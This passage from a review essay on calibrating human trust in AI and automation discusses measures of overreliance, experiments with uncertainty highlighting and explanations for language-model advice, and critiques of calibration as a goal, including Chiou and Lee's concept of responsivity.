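Researchers still disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance, and Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views. On the traditional view, which ten of the studies used, a person overrelies whenever their final answer matches wrong advice. User A did this on 24 of the 30 questions that the AI got wrong, switching to the AI's answer on nine and starting with the same wrong answer on 15. Another ten studies used Schemmer and colleagues' "appropriateness" view, which leaves out questions on which the person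 and the AI began with the same answer. That leaves 15 questions, and A overrelied on nine of them. The same answers therefore give an overreliance rate of 80% on the traditional view and 60% on the appropriateness view.

The other two studies used the "dominance" view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues developed to show whether the AI's influence helps or harms people's decisions. The AI led user A to correct 20 wrong answers and change nine right ones to wrong, a net gain of 11. It led B to correct 14 and change 15 to wrong, a net loss of one. A's 20 corrections are "beneficial over-reliance" on the dominance view but good reliance on the other two views.

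All three views depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which the person could not know at the time. In the earlier example, the discerning user follows the diagnostic aid on 50 routine cases, and it is right on 45. On the traditional view, that user overrelied on the aid in the other five, even though following it on routine cases was the best policy available.

In 2024, Ziyang Guo and colleagues proposed a way around this problem based on decision theory. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it optimally. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI, and separate the losses caused by following it too often or too rarely from those caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Users A and B followed the AI equally often, so the difference of 12 right answers comes entirely from how well they told good advice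 from bad. The method is easiest to apply in an experiment, where researchers know what information people had and how much it was worth, whereas in a hospital they would have to estimate both.

Researchers also need to measure both overreliance and underreliance. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 studies measured overreliance separately but only eight measured underreliance. A warning that made people ignore the AI completely would look successful in a study that measured only overreliance. In the example above, that warning would reduce user A's score from 71 to 60.

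Measures of reliance also don't capture why people rely on a system. User B may have accepted the AI's suggestions because they trusted it too much or because they were in a hurry. Showing B how often the AI had been wrong might reduce overtrust, but it wouldn't relieve time pressure.

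## Can calibrated trust be achieved in practice?

Lee and See's advice to designers assumes that a well-designed system can bring people's trust into line with its capability, that better-calibrated people make better decisions, and that calibration is the right goal. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, a warning might correct people's trust without changing what they do if they have no better option than following the system.

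### Can design improve calibration?

Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so their writing gives users few cues about when to doubt them. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three remedies on 400 people recruited online. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers made the advice right half the time.

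One group saw plain advice. The second saw the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it, and the third saw it with the model's less certain words highlighted in red or pink. The fourth saw the reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer themselves. When participants' first answers to the logic questions differed from the advice, they responded as follows:

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
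|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder | 71% | 56% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both made people reject significantly more wrong advice. They also seemed to make people follow less of the right advice, though these drops were not statistically significant. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice, from 1.17 to 1.62.

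That one success is weak evidence, because Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this ratio across the two tasks, and one result at p = 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The reminder was also the same on every answer, so people couldn't use it to tell which answers were wrong. If it helped, it did so by prompting them to check the reasoning, and the researchers warn that users may learn to ignore it. None of the remedies significantly improved accuracy on either task. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they had followed wrong advice or ignored right advice than after they had chosen well.

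More detail about uncertainty can even make people less careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking the uncertain parts of a language model's answer. Marking individual tokens (words or word fragments) made people agree with the model more often. Marking relations, which are coarser units, led people to do less fact-checking themselves through web searches or links. Perhaps they assumed unmarked text was safe to trust. The title of a study by Victor Ojewale and colleagues (2026), *More is not better*, suggests a similar conclusion about visual uncertainty cues, and its subtitle refers to the "fragility of trust calibration".

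Changing the wording of explanations has worked better. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine (2025) calls the overestimation the "calibration gap" and the difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones the "discrimination gap", which is close to what Lee and See called poor resolution. The method relies on the model's internal confidence, so a model that is confidently wrong would still mislead people.

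Telling people about a system's limitations in advance had less effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was.

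One group of participants saw no example predictions before starting. Three other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both. A fifth group saw both and was also warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot. The fifth group's calibration differed significantly from that of the group that saw no examples on three of six benchmarks for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. But it did not differ significantly from that of the group that saw both kinds of example without the warning. Those two groups differed only in the warning, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the warning improved calibration.

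The introductions accounted for about 3% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust was calibrated, while the set of cases a person saw accounted for about 31%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than advance information. But part of this difference comes from how calibration is calculated. Someone who rates every prediction 70% likely to be right is perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI is right 70% of the time and 20 percentage points off on a set where it is right 50%, without having learned anything from either set.

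Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never found out which predictions were right. In terms of Lee and See's feedback loop, they used the system but observed little that could correct their trust. Even people who see results may not judge an aid by its record alone. Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto (2016) found in *How users adjust trust in automation* that changes in trust also depended on how well users could do the task themselves.

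Older experiments also had mixed results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick, intuitive decisions, for example by making people decide before they see the advice. In their experiment with 199 people, it reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. All of Bo and colleagues' participants answered before seeing advice, so even the group with plain advice had a mild form of cognitive forcing. The three remedies might have made more difference to people who see the advice first, as most chatbot users do.

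Nearly all this evidence comes from short experiments with people who had no lasting stake in the task. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among their 96 papers.

### Does better calibration improve decisions?

Few researchers have tested this directly. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) asked 155 students to screen X-ray images with an automated aid whose reliability changed during the task. They measured how accurately each student judged the aid's reliability, and how well the student's judgements and trust each followed changes in it.

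Of the three measures, only accurate judgement of the aid's reliability was significantly related to performance and to noticing the aid's failures. Together the three accounted for 9% of the variation in performance and 4% of the variation in noticing failures. Even these figures may overstate the effect of calibration, since students who paid closer attention would probably have both judged the aid's reliability more accurately and performed better.

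There is much more evidence on complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

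A failure to reach complementary performance doesn't show that trust was miscalibrated. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of every kind of case, a person is right on 60%, and the person knows nothing that the AI does not. With perfectly calibrated trust, the person would always follow the AI and get 90% right, the same as the AI alone. Zhang and colleagues' participants were in a similar position, with little to add to the model.

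Complementary performance also does not show that trust is well calibrated. The wary user in the earlier example trusted the diagnostic aid 20 points too little on every case, but the two together still did better than either would have alone.

Bo and colleagues' results on logic questions show how much calibration might contribute. Participants got 36.0% right alone and 46.1% with advice. If they had known that the advice was right half the time, more often than they were, they could have followed it every time and got 50%, so correct average trust would have gained them about 4 points. If they had always known whether to believe themselves or the advice, they would have got 62.1%, a gain of another 12 points. No real user could gain all 12, because some wrong advice is as convincing as right advice.

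People may also be poor at combining an aid's evidence with their own. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was 93% reliable. They fell well short of the statistical ideal, and did about equally well whether the aid gave graded signals or just named a colour. Graded signals should help people decide how much weight to give the aid in each case, but participants apparently made little use of them.

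### Is calibration the right goal?

All of these experiments had answers that the researchers could check. Michaela Benk, who led the review of research on trust in AI described earlier, now argues that many real decisions do not. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hiker in fog who asks an AI which of two paths to take. The AI correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. But the path has no shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and suffers a head injury. Knowing that the AI was trustworthy about distances does little to help us judge whether the hiker decided well. Waiting, turning back or calling someone more experienced might have been better than either path.

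Benk and Sokol argue that calibration rests on three assumptions. There has to be a correct answer, or nobody can say how often the AI is right. The standard for judging the AI has to stay the same, although talking to an AI can change what a person wants. The decision also has to have a fixed frame, meaning its goals and options are already known. They call decisions that meet these conditions "small-world" problems and those that do not "large-world" problems.

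They also consider the reply that calibration only needs a better formal definition, such as Ziyang Guo and colleagues' comparison of people with an ideal decision-maker. They answer that this method works only once someone has decided what the options are and how much each outcome matters. Leonard Savage, whose theory of expected utility underlies such methods, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large-world problems.

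A medical example with invented numbers shows where each side is right. A man with slow-growing prostate cancer can have surgery or have doctors monitor the cancer. An AI forecasts that surgery would cut the chance of the cancer spreading within ten years from 8% to 3% but carry a 20% chance of lasting side effects. The AI recommends surgery.

Researchers can check the AI's forecasts. If the cancer spreads in about 8% of the monitored patients to whom the AI gives an 8% chance, its forecasts for that group are accurate, and the man's trust in them can be well or badly calibrated. Researchers cannot check the AI's recommendation in the same way, because it also depends on what the man cares about.

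The formal method can deal with this if he can put numbers on his priorities. Suppose he rates the harm of the cancer spreading at 100 and the harm of lasting side effects at 20. Surgery then prevents 5 points of expected harm (5% of 100) and causes 4 (20% of 20), so the AI's recommendation is right. If he rates side effects at 30, surgery causes 6 points and monitoring is better. The calculation also shows that he needs to decide whether side effects would be more or less than a quarter as bad for him as the cancer spreading.

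But suppose he starts at 20, discusses the side effects with the AI, and ends at 30. Following its recommendation was appropriate before the conversation but not afterwards, although the forecasts were equally accurate. He also can't learn from the calculation that he has left out radiotherapy. If someone suggests it, he can add it and recalculate, but he needs help listing the options before the formal method is useful.

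Benk and Sokol's objection therefore applies much more to the recommendation than to the forecasts. Lee and See's concept of functional specificity covers part of the difference, since the man could trust the AI's forecasts and still be wary of its advice, but the concept doesn't help him work out what he wants. Benk and Sokol propose AI that helps people choose a strategy and structure the decision, but they offer no experiment showing that people decide better with it. They also concede that it is hard to judge decisions by how people made them, because most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

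### Lee's own revision

Lee had questioned the goal of calibration five years earlier. In *Trusting Automation* (2021, in print 2023), Chiou and Lee argued that designers should make automation that supports "trusting", an ongoing process in which people and machines respond to each other, rather than aim for maximum or calibrated trust. They proposed this change because automation had become more capable and organisations less hierarchical. A person who once supervised a machine may now work alongside it, sometimes with different goals.

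They wanted researchers to study this process through four aspects of working with automation. Li (2023) explains these in more detail in *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, a dissertation that Lee supervised. The "situation" is the set of choices, incentives and possibly competing goals that make trust matter. "Semiotics" covers the information that people and machines exchange. "Sequence" is the order and timing of their decisions, and "strategy" covers the actions open to them that could encourage cooperation.

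A system supports the process of trusting through what Chiou and Lee call "responsivity". *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, by Chiou and Jessica Lee (not John D. Lee), defines responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations.

The Royal Majesty case shows how this differs from calibration. To calibrate the officers' trust, designers could have made it obvious on the bridge that the GPS had switched to dead reckoning. A responsive system would also have detected that the officers were still plotting its positions as if nothing had changed, interrupted them, and suggested comparing those positions with the independent radio system. If an officer had then entered a position from the radio, the system could have corrected its estimate, so the officers and the automation would have influenced each other.

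The evidence for responsivity is still thin. Jessica Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, describe a questionnaire that covers, for example, whether a machine detects when a person has missed something important. In a survey, machines scored higher on tasks that suited them than on tasks that did not. The questionnaire could therefore partly measure ordinary capability, especially as one item is about whether the machine has the resources it needs to do its job.

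The same team designed an experiment in which 110 people use a language model to search hundreds of news documents for a terrorist threat. In pilot data, a version meant to be more responsive scored higher for responsivity. This suggests people can recognise responsivity, but the team still lists how it relates to trust and performance as an open question.

Some features that make a machine seem like a good partner may also raise trust without justification. In a space exploration game that Li designed, people invested more over time in an AI teammate whose voice was meant to sound trustworthy. Such a voice is not evidence that the AI is capable or has good intentions. Lee and See warned designers about humanlike voices in 2004.

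Chiou and Lee's proposal works better as an extension of the 2004 feedback loop than as a new goal, which is how they present it. In the equation given earlier for that loop, trust moves towards C, the level that the system's capability warrants, and nothing the person does affects C. A responsive system adapts to the person, and this changes C. Trust can still be too high or too low as C changes.

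Responsivity is itself a capability, so people can overtrust it too. If the Royal Majesty's officers had believed that the system would interrupt them whenever they missed something, they would have had even less reason to check the radio. If the system had then failed to detect their mistake, the ship could still have run aground.
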